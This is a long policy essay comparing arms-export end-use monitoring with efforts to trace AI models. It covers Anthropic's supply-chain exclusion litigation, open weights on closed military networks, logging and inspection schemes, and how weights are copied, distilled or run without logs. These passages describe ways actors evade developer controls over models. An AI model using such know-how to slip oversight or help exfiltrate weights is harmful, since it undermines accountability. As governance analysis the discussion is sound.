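Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she concluded that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

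The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some uses, and that this counts as manipulation even though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

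The judges also differed on Anthropic's position on the disputed operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

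The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning makes it risky for any developer that sells to the Pentagon to control how its models are used. Training a model to refuse forbidden uses is one of the few controls that still works when the developer can't see the prompts, but under this ruling that training can justify excluding the developer. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

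The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the FASCSA exclusion stands, and Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the government's other measures.

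### The Pentagon traces Claude

After the exclusion, the department had to trace Claude inside its contractors' products. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, though contractors need not do so unless a contracting officer directs them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses.

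Indirect use is hard to define. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products with "Anthropic-assisted work product" embedded in them. If a programmer used Claude to write part of a radar program in 2025, the radar doesn't need Claude to run, and inspecting the finished program probably won't reveal who or what wrote it. The Department of Homeland Security planned to block Anthropic's tools at its firewall, which would stop employees from reaching a hosted service but would not affect a contractor that uses Claude on its own network.

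### Open weights on a closed network

Anthropic had a contract, a usage policy and a next version it could withhold, but the developer of an open-weight model may have none of these. IANS reports that the House committees examined Chinese military procurement records and found a July 2026 tender for a People's Liberation Army (PLA) cyber training facility that required integrating DeepSeek. The buyer in a second military project wanted models from four Chinese companies on a system with no internet connection.

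A contractor can meet such a requirement by downloading the weights once and carrying them in on a disk. The developers need not be parties to the contract, and they would receive no logs. The developers may have closer dealings with the army than the tenders show.

A tender is good evidence of an intended use, since the buyer has described it in writing and plans to pay for it. It doesn't prove that anyone built the system or that soldiers use it, and tenders are no longer a useful source if the army stops publishing them. The committees also noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. This overlap reveals little about those companies, because Airbnb's copy of Qwen has no connection to a copy on a Chinese military network.

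The tenders follow an earlier case involving an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT from a Llama model. Meta's usage policy prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it had no account to close. The use became known because the researchers had published a paper describing it. Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

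People outside a closed network sometimes learn how a model was used from the victims. In late September and early October 2026, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite public reports that the intruders used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek would not necessarily have seen this traffic, because the intruders could have run the model on a rented server.

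### What a checkable end-use statement would contain

Arms exporters often ask the buyer's government to sign a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. A supplier of M could ask for something similar, but the certificate has to make claims that an inspector could find to be false. If a ministry receives M's weights for summarising maintenance reports, a certificate that reads only "for logistics support" would be almost useless, because nearly anything the ministry does could fit that description.

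| Subject | Too vague to check | Checkable | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "An AI system based on M" | Hashes of M's files and of every add-on | An inspector with access to the machines |
| Users | "The ministry" | Named units and contractors, with the number of accounts | An auditor with the account records |
| Location | "Government premises" | The identity of each server and the number of copies | An inspector, or attestation reports |
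| Purpose | "Logistics support" | Every database and system that M reads from or writes to | An inspector with the network settings |
| Forbidden uses | "No improper use" | Defined acts, such as passing M's output to a weapon without a named officer's recorded approval | An inspector with the logs and approval records |
| Changes | "We will keep the supplier informed" | Written notice before M gets a new connection, a new user or further training | The supplier, by comparing notices with inspections |

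The list of connections is probably the most useful entry. An inspector can't observe what an officer intends, but can see that M has access to the targeting database when the ministry said M would read only maintenance reports. The list would not reveal an officer who copies answers by hand, so the inspector also needs the logs.

The inspector wouldn't have to read all of them. If a share f of the requests breaks the agreement, a random sample of n requests contains at least one of them with probability

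P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the ministry sends 250,000 requests a month and 250 of them, or 0.1 percent, concern targets. A sample of 300 requests would include at least one of these about 26 percent of the time, and a sample of 3,000 about 95 percent of the time. At a minute each, reading 3,000 requests takes 50 hours. The inspector must also recognise a forbidden request on sight, and the forty intercepted messages show that this is not always possible.

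The sample is useless if the ministry can delete log entries before it is taken. A logging program can number the entries and include in each one a hash of the entry before it, so that a deletion leaves a visible break. The ministry could still rewrite the whole log unless it regularly gave the latest hash to somebody outside. It could also run a second copy of M with no log. Attestation would help show that the declared servers were running the approved logging program, but it would not find a copy running on undeclared servers.

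A ministry is unlikely to let the developer's employees read its requests. It might accept a security-cleared inspector who reports only whether the statement still holds. The inspector could come from an agency of the ministry's own government or, for a foreign buyer, from the licensing state. The parties would also have to agree in advance how quickly the developer must answer a request for an exception, which Anthropic and the Pentagon evidently had not done.

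The developer would learn little from such a statement under the Pentagon's preferred clause, which allows a customer to put M to any lawful use. An inspector would have to judge the legality of each operation, and the customer would be promising only what the law already requires. HSF Kramer noted in June that the US government had proposed similar terms for all the AI tools it buys.

People who download open weights do not sign a statement about how they will use the model. A developer could require one before each download, but a single signatory could then post the file publicly. An army could run that copy on a closed network without dealing with the developer.

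## How conventional weapons are followed after sale

The certificate that an arms exporter asks a foreign government to sign is one step in a procedure that starts in the factory and can last as long as the weapon exists. If an American company sells 500 automatic rifles to the army of a friendly country, the US government will want to be able to identify each rifle years later and hold the army to its promises.

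### Marks, licence and certificate

The manufacturer stamps each rifle with its name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. Under the International Tracing Instrument, which UN member states adopted in 2005, the mark should go on an essential part such as the frame, so that replacing the barrel does not remove it. The importing country should add its own mark. Manufacturers should keep production records for at least 30 years, and states should keep import and export records for at least 20. The Instrument is politically but not legally binding. It covers small arms and light weapons but not ammunition. Cartridges and hand grenades usually carry only a lot number, which thousands of items may share.

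The company then applies to the State Department for an export licence. The department compares the names on the application with a watch list of about 295,000 entries. In fiscal year 2025 it reviewed 173,514 possible matches, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm that summarises the department's annual reports. If the US government sells the rifles itself through the Foreign Military Sales programme, the buyer signs a letter of offer and acceptance with similar conditions.

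Automatic rifles count as "significant military equipment", so the US State Department will not issue an export licence until it has a signed Nontransfer and Use Certificate, form DSP-83. Up to four parties sign the form, which names the American seller, the end user and the country of final destination, and lists the quantity, description and value of the goods.

| Signer | What the signer certifies |
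|---|---|
| Foreign consignee, which receives the shipment | It is importing the rifles for the named end user and will not send them elsewhere without State's written approval |
| Foreign end user, here the army | It is the end user, and will not re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the rifles outside the country or to anyone else without that approval |
| Foreign government, if State requires its signature | It will not authorise re-export or resale without that approval |
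| American seller | It has not altered the form since the others signed |

The army's promise covers transfers at home as well as abroad, so the army would need approval even to give 50 of the rifles to the border police.

An end-user certificate is only as reliable as the person who signs it. According to a UN panel, an official in Burkina Faso signed one for 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons in 1999, and the weapons soon went on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. The Ukrainian exporter had a genuine government certificate.

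### Consent to pass a weapon on

If an army that bought American rifles later wants to give them to a neighbouring country, it must first ask the US State Department. The department considers the new recipient and purpose much as it would for a new sale, and the recipient must accept the same restrictions. The army also needs permission to scrap a weapon or put it to a new use. For a large transfer, the department may have to notify Congress.

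A supplier can refuse to let a buyer pass its weapons to another country. In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft gun. Switzerland refused because its law does not allow arms exports to a country at war. The rule worked because Germany, which had bought the ammunition years earlier and kept it in its own depots, asked for permission and respected the refusal.

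Under American law, a buyer that substantially violates its agreement can become ineligible for further American weapons, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The violation may concern what the buyer used the weapons for, whom it gave them to or how well it guarded them. The buyer stays ineligible until the president determines that the violation has ended and the buyer has given satisfactory assurances that it won't happen again.

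### American parts in foreign weapons

The United States applies the same consent rule to weapons that other countries build with American parts. If a part is on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items, it stays under State's control after a foreign company installs it. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule, because State looks through the finished product to the part inside. In 1977 the Carter administration used its control over the American-designed engine in the Israeli-built Kfir fighter to stop Israel from selling the aircraft to Ecuador.

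For dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, BIS applies a percentage rule:

US share = value of controlled American parts ÷ price of the finished product × 100

Only American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination country count. A foreign product generally comes under BIS's rules if these parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran. For some sensitive goods and destinations, any controlled American content is enough.

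Suppose a foreign company sells a surveillance drone for $200,000, and controlled American parts make up $40,000 of the price. The share is 20 percent, so the company can sell the drone to Brazil without asking BIS, but not to Iran. If the company adds a $500 component from the Munitions List, it needs the State Department's consent for every sale abroad. Some European manufacturers avoid American components for this reason and advertise their products as free of them.

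Both rules depend on someone knowing what is in the product. A manufacturer can check its parts list, but an American official looking at a drone in a third country usually can't.

### Delivery checks and Blue Lantern

Some exporting states ask the importing state's authorities for a delivery verification, a document confirming that the goods entered the country. The document helps reveal when a shipment has disappeared on the way. Once the 500 rifles have arrived, tracking them depends on people inspecting them in person.

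State's programme for commercial sales is called Blue Lantern. CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, a copy of the regulation, shows that the programme covers every weapons export made under State's rules. American embassy staff may check before State grants the licence, between the licence and shipment, or after delivery. Before the licence, they mainly check whether the buyer exists, placed the order and can store the goods safely. For the 500 rifles, they might ask the army to confirm the order and then visit the armoury.

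The results below come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, including its summaries for fiscal years 2019 and 2024, and from the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter for 2022.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Share of closed cases with an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 187 | More than 40% |
| 2022 | 305 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 36% |
| 2025 | More than 390 | 27% |

In 2025 State closed more than 350 cases, of which about 95 had an unfavourable result. The foreign party's refusal to cooperate was a cause in 55 of those. In 20, staff could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. An unfavourable result therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone diverted a weapon. In response, State may deny the licence, remove a party from it, add the party to the watch list or refer the case for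 enforcement.

State uses the watch list to pick out suspicious transactions, so the checked cases should be worse than average, and the share of all American arms exports with problems is probably below a quarter. The regional figures are particularly unreliable. South and Central Asia's unfavourable rate rose from 16.7 to 50 percent in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks begun in 2025, or 4 percent.

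### Golden Sentry and the weapons in Ukraine

The Defense Department runs a separate programme, Golden Sentry, for weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. It has two levels of monitoring. At the level that covers most weapons, American officials posted to the recipient country make at least one routine check each quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. During one such visit, an official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested that country's army had moved them to an unauthorised unit.

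The second level, enhanced monitoring, covers 21 types of weapon that are especially sensitive or easy to divert, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and some night-vision devices. Officials inspect the stores and count each item by serial number once a year. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

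War makes this much harder. The American embassy in Kyiv closed after Russia invaded in February 2022, and officials resumed limited counts inside Ukraine only that October. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that about $1 billion of Ukraine's $1.7 billion in sensitive items was overdue for a count. According to Federal Times (2024), most of the overdue items were night-vision devices. The inspector general found no diversion, but had not set out to look for it.

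The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of items overdue for a count fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024, although the value of the sensitive weapons in Ukraine had grown to $2.6 billion. An item is overdue if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last count.

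Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own quarterly reports. The Pentagon had decided in late 2022 to let the Ukrainian army count weapons and report the serial numbers itself. When the army reported a missile fired, lost or destroyed, American officials took it off the overdue list. That is reasonable bookkeeping, but it depends on the army's reports being accurate, and the army had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up that it later found in its stores.

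About two-thirds of the items still overdue for a count in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and 91 percent of those had never been counted in Ukraine. The inspector general thought soldiers had probably fired many of the missiles before anyone was recording serial numbers. This is the most likely explanation, but nobody can now check it for each missile.

There was another gap in tracking weapons that came from third countries. An ally that wanted to give Ukraine its American missiles asked State for consent as usual, but State and the Pentagon had no agreed procedure for telling the American officials in Ukraine that the missiles were coming. Those officials were responsible for following the weapons but did not know about transfers that State had authorised. The database had no inventory information for 30 percent of the items that arrived this way.

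The latest report from the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American spending on the war in Ukraine, covers the period ending 30 June 2026. In it, US European Command says the Pentagon has found no credible evidence that American weapons there have been diverted or misused. That statement does not cover weapons that Russian forces capture in battle, which the Pentagon does not count as diversion. State Department staff also can't travel close to the front, where weapons are most likely to go missing. It would be surprising if no weapons had been diverted in a war on this scale, but after four years a large organised trade in them would probably have left some evidence.

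American officials had similar trouble in Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post, they largely met the enhanced monitoring requirements there until Hamas attacked in October 2023, but then could not make many of the required visits. Dayton Daily News reports that by November 2024 they had done the required checks on only 44 percent of the sensitive items available for inspection. Defense News (2025) adds that the Pentagon's auditors blamed staffing constraints and wartime conditions.

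### The Swiss hand grenades

Switzerland began to demand a right of inspection after its paperwork failed to prevent a diversion. In 2003 the state-owned company RUAG exported 225,162 hand grenades to the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) licenses Swiss arms exports. According to its *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria*, the UAE armed forces signed a declaration at director level that they would not re-export the grenades.

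At the end of June 2012, a reporter travelling with Syrian rebels photographed a Swiss-made grenade in Marea, a town north of Aleppo. Two Swiss newspapers published the picture. Switzerland had not exported arms to Syria since 1998, so someone had passed the grenade on. SECO linked it to the 2003 shipment but was cautious at first, partly because no photograph showed where the reporter had found it.

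The Swiss government suspended arms exports to the UAE. TagesWoche's *Swiss freeze arms exports to Arab Emirates* reports that the UAE had been the largest buyer of Swiss arms the year before, with orders worth 266 million francs, mostly for training aircraft. The economics ministry soon lifted the ban, in the same week that the two countries set up a joint commission to investigate, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss lift arms export ban to Arab Emirates*.

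The commission reported on 21 September. Associated Press' *Swiss say grenades sent to UAE ended up in Syria* (2012) recounts the commission's finding that the UAE had given part of the shipment to Jordan in 2004 to help it fight terrorism. The Swiss government said the grenades "evidently" reached Syria from there but did not explain how. The transfer to Jordan was fairly well established because the UAE had taken part in the inquiry, but the last and most damaging step, from Jordan to Syria, was an inference.

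The gift to Jordan broke the declaration even if Jordan used the grenades as the UAE intended. Had the UAE asked first, Switzerland could have refused, or agreed on condition that Jordan made the same promise. Because the UAE did not ask, Switzerland did not know for eight years that it should also be asking about Jordan's army.

Switzerland then tightened its rules. According to Al Defaiya's *Switzerland Lifts Freeze on Weapon Exports to UAE* (2012), any new application to export arms to the UAE had to include a declaration giving Switzerland the right to inspect the weapons on site after delivery. The UAE also assured Switzerland in writing that it had re-exported no other Swiss arms. The Swiss government announced a review of earlier exports to several countries and asked two ministries to draft stricter rules on declarations (*Swiss hand grenades in Syria*, 2012). Swiss law now lets SECO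 demand the right to inspect when it sees a high risk that a buyer will pass weapons on, and Swiss officials have visited buyers in many countries.

Germany started a similar programme as a trial in 2017, with a first inspection in India. It covers small arms sold to state buyers outside the EU, NATO and a few countries Germany treats the same way. The buyer agrees to the visit in its end-use certificate, and German officials check the serial numbers of the stored weapons against the delivery papers.

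The grenades would have been harder to inspect because armies use up grenades in training. An inspector who found 180,000 of the 225,162 would have had to decide whether soldiers had thrown the rest. Without individual serial numbers, the inspector would have relied mostly on the army's own records, but might still have asked about Jordan.

### Tracing a weapon found in a war zone

A rifle is easier to trace than a grenade because it has its own serial number. Under the International Tracing Instrument, a trace runs backwards from the place where someone found the weapon:

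1. Investigators record the make, model, calibre, serial number and any import mark.
2. Their government sends these to the country that made the rifle, or to the last country that marked it as an import.
3. Officials there search the manufacturer's and the export records for the first buyer.
4. The investigators' government asks the buyer's country what happened next, and continues until the records run out.

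If the army sold one of the 500 rifles illegally, the trace should lead to the army. It will not show which officer sold the rifle or how it crossed the border. The trace can also fail at the first step. Factories in many countries have made Kalashnikov-type rifles, and if the country is misidentified, the request goes to a government with no record of the weapon. A government may also refuse to answer, for example on grounds of national security.

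Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, traces weapons independently. Its investigators go to war zones, photograph weapons that local forces have captured, and ask manufacturers and governments about the serial numbers. It can't compel anyone to answer, but a company that sold the weapon lawfully has good reason to show it.

In 2017 Conflict Armament Research published a study of more than 40,000 items recovered from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria over about three years. One was an anti-tank missile shipped from a factory in the European Union to the United States. Within two months of leaving the factory, it had been used by Islamic State and recovered in Iraq. According to the study, the United States had bought such weapons under contracts that barred it from passing them on, then broke that commitment by supplying them to Syrian rebels. The United States requires the same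 commitment from its own customers and monitors their compliance through Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry.

One traced weapon proves very little about the rest of its shipment, since a soldier may have lost it in battle or sold it privately. Investigators learn more when several weapons from one shipment turn up together, especially if their serial numbers are close, because this suggests that somebody diverted them as a batch.

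### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, sets common rules for states that would otherwise rely only on their own laws and contracts. It covers tanks, aircraft, warships and missiles as well as small arms. Articles 8 to 11 deal with the route from exporter to end user.

| Article | What a member state must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 8, import | Give the exporting state, on request, relevant information for its risk assessment; regulate imports where necessary | Whether to provide an end-user certificate or something else |
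| 9, transit | Regulate arms passing through its territory, where necessary and feasible | When that is |
| 10, brokering | Regulate arms brokers under its jurisdiction | Whether brokers must register or get written permission |
| 11, diversion | Take measures to prevent diversion; assess the risk before exporting; respond to a diversion it detects | Which measures to take, such as refusing the export, warning other states or investigating |

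Article 11 matters most for following weapons after sale because it places duties on the importing and transit states as well as the exporter. Under such a rule, the UAE would have had to take steps to prevent the grenades from being diverted, whatever the contract said. But the treaty does not require inspections after delivery and has no inspectors of its own. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not. Russia has not joined.

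### What critics say

Critics mostly accept the rules and complain that governments don't apply them firmly enough. Their simplest complaint is that there are too few inspections. The State Department decides on roughly 20,000 weapons licence applications a year, and about 2 in every 100 lead to a Blue Lantern check. A supporter would answer that the checks go to the riskiest cases and discourage other buyers from diverting weapons. This is plausible, though nobody can count the diversions prevented by the possibility of a check.

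BIS checks the commercial firearms exports that the Commerce Department licenses. GAO found staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties among the officials who do these checks. The same official may help American companies sell in a country and then inspect their customers. The Swiss Federal Audit Office similarly wanted SECO to keep a critical distance from the arms companies it supervises. It also called for more audits of Swiss manufacturers, although these audits draw on the same staff as inspections abroad.

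Inspectors normally announce their visits, because they can't enter a foreign army's stores without its permission. This gives the army time to hide violations. If it has given rifles away, it would have to get the same ones back, since inspectors can check serial numbers. Misuse is easier to hide, because the army can return its vehicles to the right unit for a day and the inspector will find nothing wrong.

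GAO pointed out in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were also not designed to show whether a buyer used weapons for authorised purposes. An annual count could find all 500 rifles in their racks even if the army had used them to shoot protesters. Twelve of the incidents in the Pentagon's tracker came to light through news reports or social media, as the Swiss case did.

The most serious criticism is of how governments respond to violations they learn about. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations by foreign buyers, while the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Many of the others may have been minor, but State usually couldn't show that it had decided they were. In one case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracker contained the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed, but the State official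 responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official did not remember a report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

GAO studied 12 incidents closely. While State was investigating them, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners involved. GAO did not establish that State was protecting allies, and officials blamed competing work. The Intercept (2025) emphasises that Pentagon staff had to decide for themselves what to report, because State had given them no clear guidance. A Defense Department official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country.

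Raising a problem informally with the army is probably the quickest way to get a broken storeroom lock replaced, but it is a poor response to a missing missile, because the officials who approve the next sale may never hear about it. State has acted on a proven violation at least once, pausing security assistance to a country that had made an unauthorised transfer and moving millions of dollars elsewhere. It agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to write procedures for deciding which cases to report to Congress.

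## Whether AI models can be traced as weapons are

The United States can follow its 500 rifles, with gaps, because each one has a number, a buyer who signed for it and an armoury that an inspector can visit. Someone who wants similar rules for AI could point out that governments already have the forms and the staff. M's developer would mark the model, get a signed certificate from each foreign customer, forbid onward transfer without consent and arrange for inspections. The argument has six premises, all roughly true of rifles:

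1. The item is a distinct object that an inspector can recognise.
2. Copies are costly to make.
3. The item stays somewhere an inspector can go.
4. The recipients are few, and the supplier knows who they are.
5. The supplier keeps a hold on the buyer through spare parts, updates or a way to shut the item off.
6. Misuse leaves evidence that points back to the buyer.

Whether an AI model can be traced as weapons are depends on how people get it. A customer may use it through a hosted service, hold its weights under a licence or download open weights, and a rival may have trained another model on its outputs (distillation).

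### Recognising and counting copies

The markings on a captured rifle let an investigator identify both its type and the individual rifle. An investigator can often identify the type of an AI model too. Hashes identify unaltered files, and *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash already checks the hashes of model files. If someone has fine-tuned the model, an investigator who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can still show where it came from. Sending the model prompts gives a less certain answer.

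*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurement because their warheads differed. The paper argues that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. An inspector might therefore prove that a ministry's model came from M without knowing whether the ministry had made it more dangerous.

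Investigators usually can't tell which copy of M someone has, because all copies of a file are identical. If M's weights turn up on a hostile army's server, their hashes don't show which customer passed them on. The developer could plant a different secret string in each customer's copy, much as an importing country stamps its own mark on a rifle, but it would need access to the stolen copy to look for the string. This doesn't work for open weights, because everyone downloads the same file. If someone has distilled M into a student model, investigators may find no trace of M in it unless M's answers had a watermark.

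Copying M takes minutes. Suppose it has a trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each:

10¹² weights × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 GB

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 400 seconds

The whole of M therefore takes just under seven minutes to transfer on a 10-gigabit line. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, it would take about 11 hours, or one night. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a real open-weight model, has 550 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they would take less than four minutes on the 10-gigabit line.

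The sender of model weights also keeps the original. If the army gives 50 of its 500 rifles to the border police, an inspector will find 450 left. If a ministry sends M to its police, it still has M, and an inspector will find as many files as the ministry declared. Weights therefore have no equivalent of the annual count by serial number.

A large file does help a supplier that watches its own network to detect theft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that unauthorised copying may be easier to detect when a model takes up terabytes. If M's developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief needs nearly six days to extract the 500 GB. But the limit does not stop a customer who already has the weights from sharing them.

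Running the copy costs more than making it. M needs 500 GB of fast memory, and Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB, so a recipient would want a server with eight of them, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. An army can afford that, but a lone criminal would probably have to rent. Smaller models need less hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that people now run compressed models on consumer hardware, without a cloud provider who might notice.

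### Places and recipients

M's developer doesn't need a ministry's permission to inspect a hosted model, because the model is in the developer's or a cloud provider's data centre. Licensed weights start in a declared place too, but inspecting the declared server doesn't reveal copies on other servers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring a model's use requires monitoring every running copy. One approach is to keep the weights at a few secure sites, but protecting them there against the most capable states could take many years, so this approach suits future models more than current ones.

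Hosted access compares worst with arms sales in its number of recipients. The 500 rifles went to one army, while a popular chatbot has millions of users. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the company was closing on the order of millions of accounts a week that facilitated distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic's published cases involve thousands of accounts each, so he may have been counting much broader sweeps. Even if the true number is far smaller, no licensing office could examine customers at that rate.

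A developer that licenses weights may have only a few dozen customers, and can check them as carefully as an arms exporter would. Nobody has a customer list for open weights. If a rival distills a model, the original developer may learn the rival's name but would not know where the distilled model went next, as the rival would.

### Control after the sale

Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution Washington stopped supplying parts, and Iran could keep only some of the aircraft flying, which it did by stripping others and buying parts illegally. Withholding support can fail if suppliers continue to provide it. The House Select Committee on China found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories maintain restricted chipmaking tools.

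M's weights do not wear out, so a licensed customer who loses the developer's support still has a model that works as well as it did on the first day, though it will fall behind newer ones. Expiring licence keys would give the developer more control, if the customer accepted them and could not get around them. The developer has no control over open weights. A rival that has trained its own model on M's answers needs M only when it wants new answers, for instance to learn the skills of a new version.

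A supplier that hosts its model has more control over its product than any arms exporter has. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours in June 2026, while the United States cannot stop an exported rifle from firing. This control makes foreign customers nervous and is one reason some of them prefer open weights.

A hosted model's use is also easier to trace than a weapon's, because the supplier can log every request. A rifle maker would need a report of every shot, including what the soldier was aiming at, to have comparable information. But the logs may not identify a reseller's customers or show who acts on an answer.

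A customer who has a model's weights also has the logs of its use. With open weights, evidence from a victim may identify the model but not the person who ran it. A rifle trace at least leads to a first buyer who can answer questions, but open weights have no first buyer.

| Premise | Hosted access | Weights under licence | Open weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable object | Yes, for whoever runs it | Yes, with access to the files | The model, but not whose copy | Rarely, without a watermark |
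| Costly copies | The user gets no copy, but can resell access | No | No | The first is costly; later ones are not |
| A place to inspect | Yes, the supplier's data centres | Declared servers only | No | Only if the rival allows it |
| Few, known recipients | No | Yes, at first | No | The rival, perhaps; not its customers |
| Continuing hold | Strong | Over future versions; more with expiring keys | None | Only over new answers |
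| Evidence that points back | Yes, to an account | Through the customer's logs or a planted mark | To the model, not the user | To the accounts that collected the answers |

An arms-style tracing system would suit licensed weights best on the day of delivery and less well over time. With open weights, there would not even be a designated recipient to sign an end-user certificate. Hosted access can be traced well without borrowing much from arms control, provided the supplier can find out who is behind its accounts.

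### Other comparisons

An AI model file may be more like the technical data that arms law also covers, such as missile drawings, than like a rifle. An engineer can email such data abroad. Inspectors can't search every laptop, so the State Department restricts who may see the data and relies on prosecutors to punish people who share it. In 2008 a jury convicted John Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of sharing data from an Air Force drone project with a Chinese and an Iranian student. The university's export-control officer had warned him beforehand.

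This works better than inspection for licensed weights, because a supplier can name the few people who handle the file and hold each of them accountable. But a leak of M's weights would be worse than the theft of a weapon drawing, because the thief could use the weights the same day, while someone with a stolen drawing still needs engineers and a factory.

Technical data mostly leaves the State Department's control once it is public. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to a stricter precedent, the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default. Even this has not stopped publication. In 1979 the government got a court order blocking an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

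Encryption software is an even closer parallel to open weights. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. After Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, it spread abroad over the internet, and investigators looked into his case for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people abroad could legally buy and scan. By 2000 the government had largely given up controlling encryption exports. Published encryption source code is now generally free of export control, in some cases after an email to BIS and the NSA.

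Gomes writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and he is right about what happens after release. Before release, though, a model is much harder to make. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a textbook, but training M took 3×10²⁵ operations, which few organisations can afford. A state can gain some time by persuading them to hold back a model, which it could never do with encryption.

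The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, added controls related to "intrusion software" in 2013. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls this the closest precedent for multinational export controls on a category of software. The members defined the category by function, roughly as software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. They controlled the systems that create and operate it. When BIS proposed a US version in 2015, security researchers protested that it would cover tools and reports they exchange across borders every day. The Wassenaar members added exceptions in 2017, and the US rule took effect only in 2022.

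Defining dangerous models by function would create the same problem on a larger scale, because M uses the same weights to summarise a contract and to find a flaw in a bank's software. The intrusion-software controls also did less than their supporters hoped. Israel, which is not a member but follows similar lists, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, but investigators still found it on journalists' phones.

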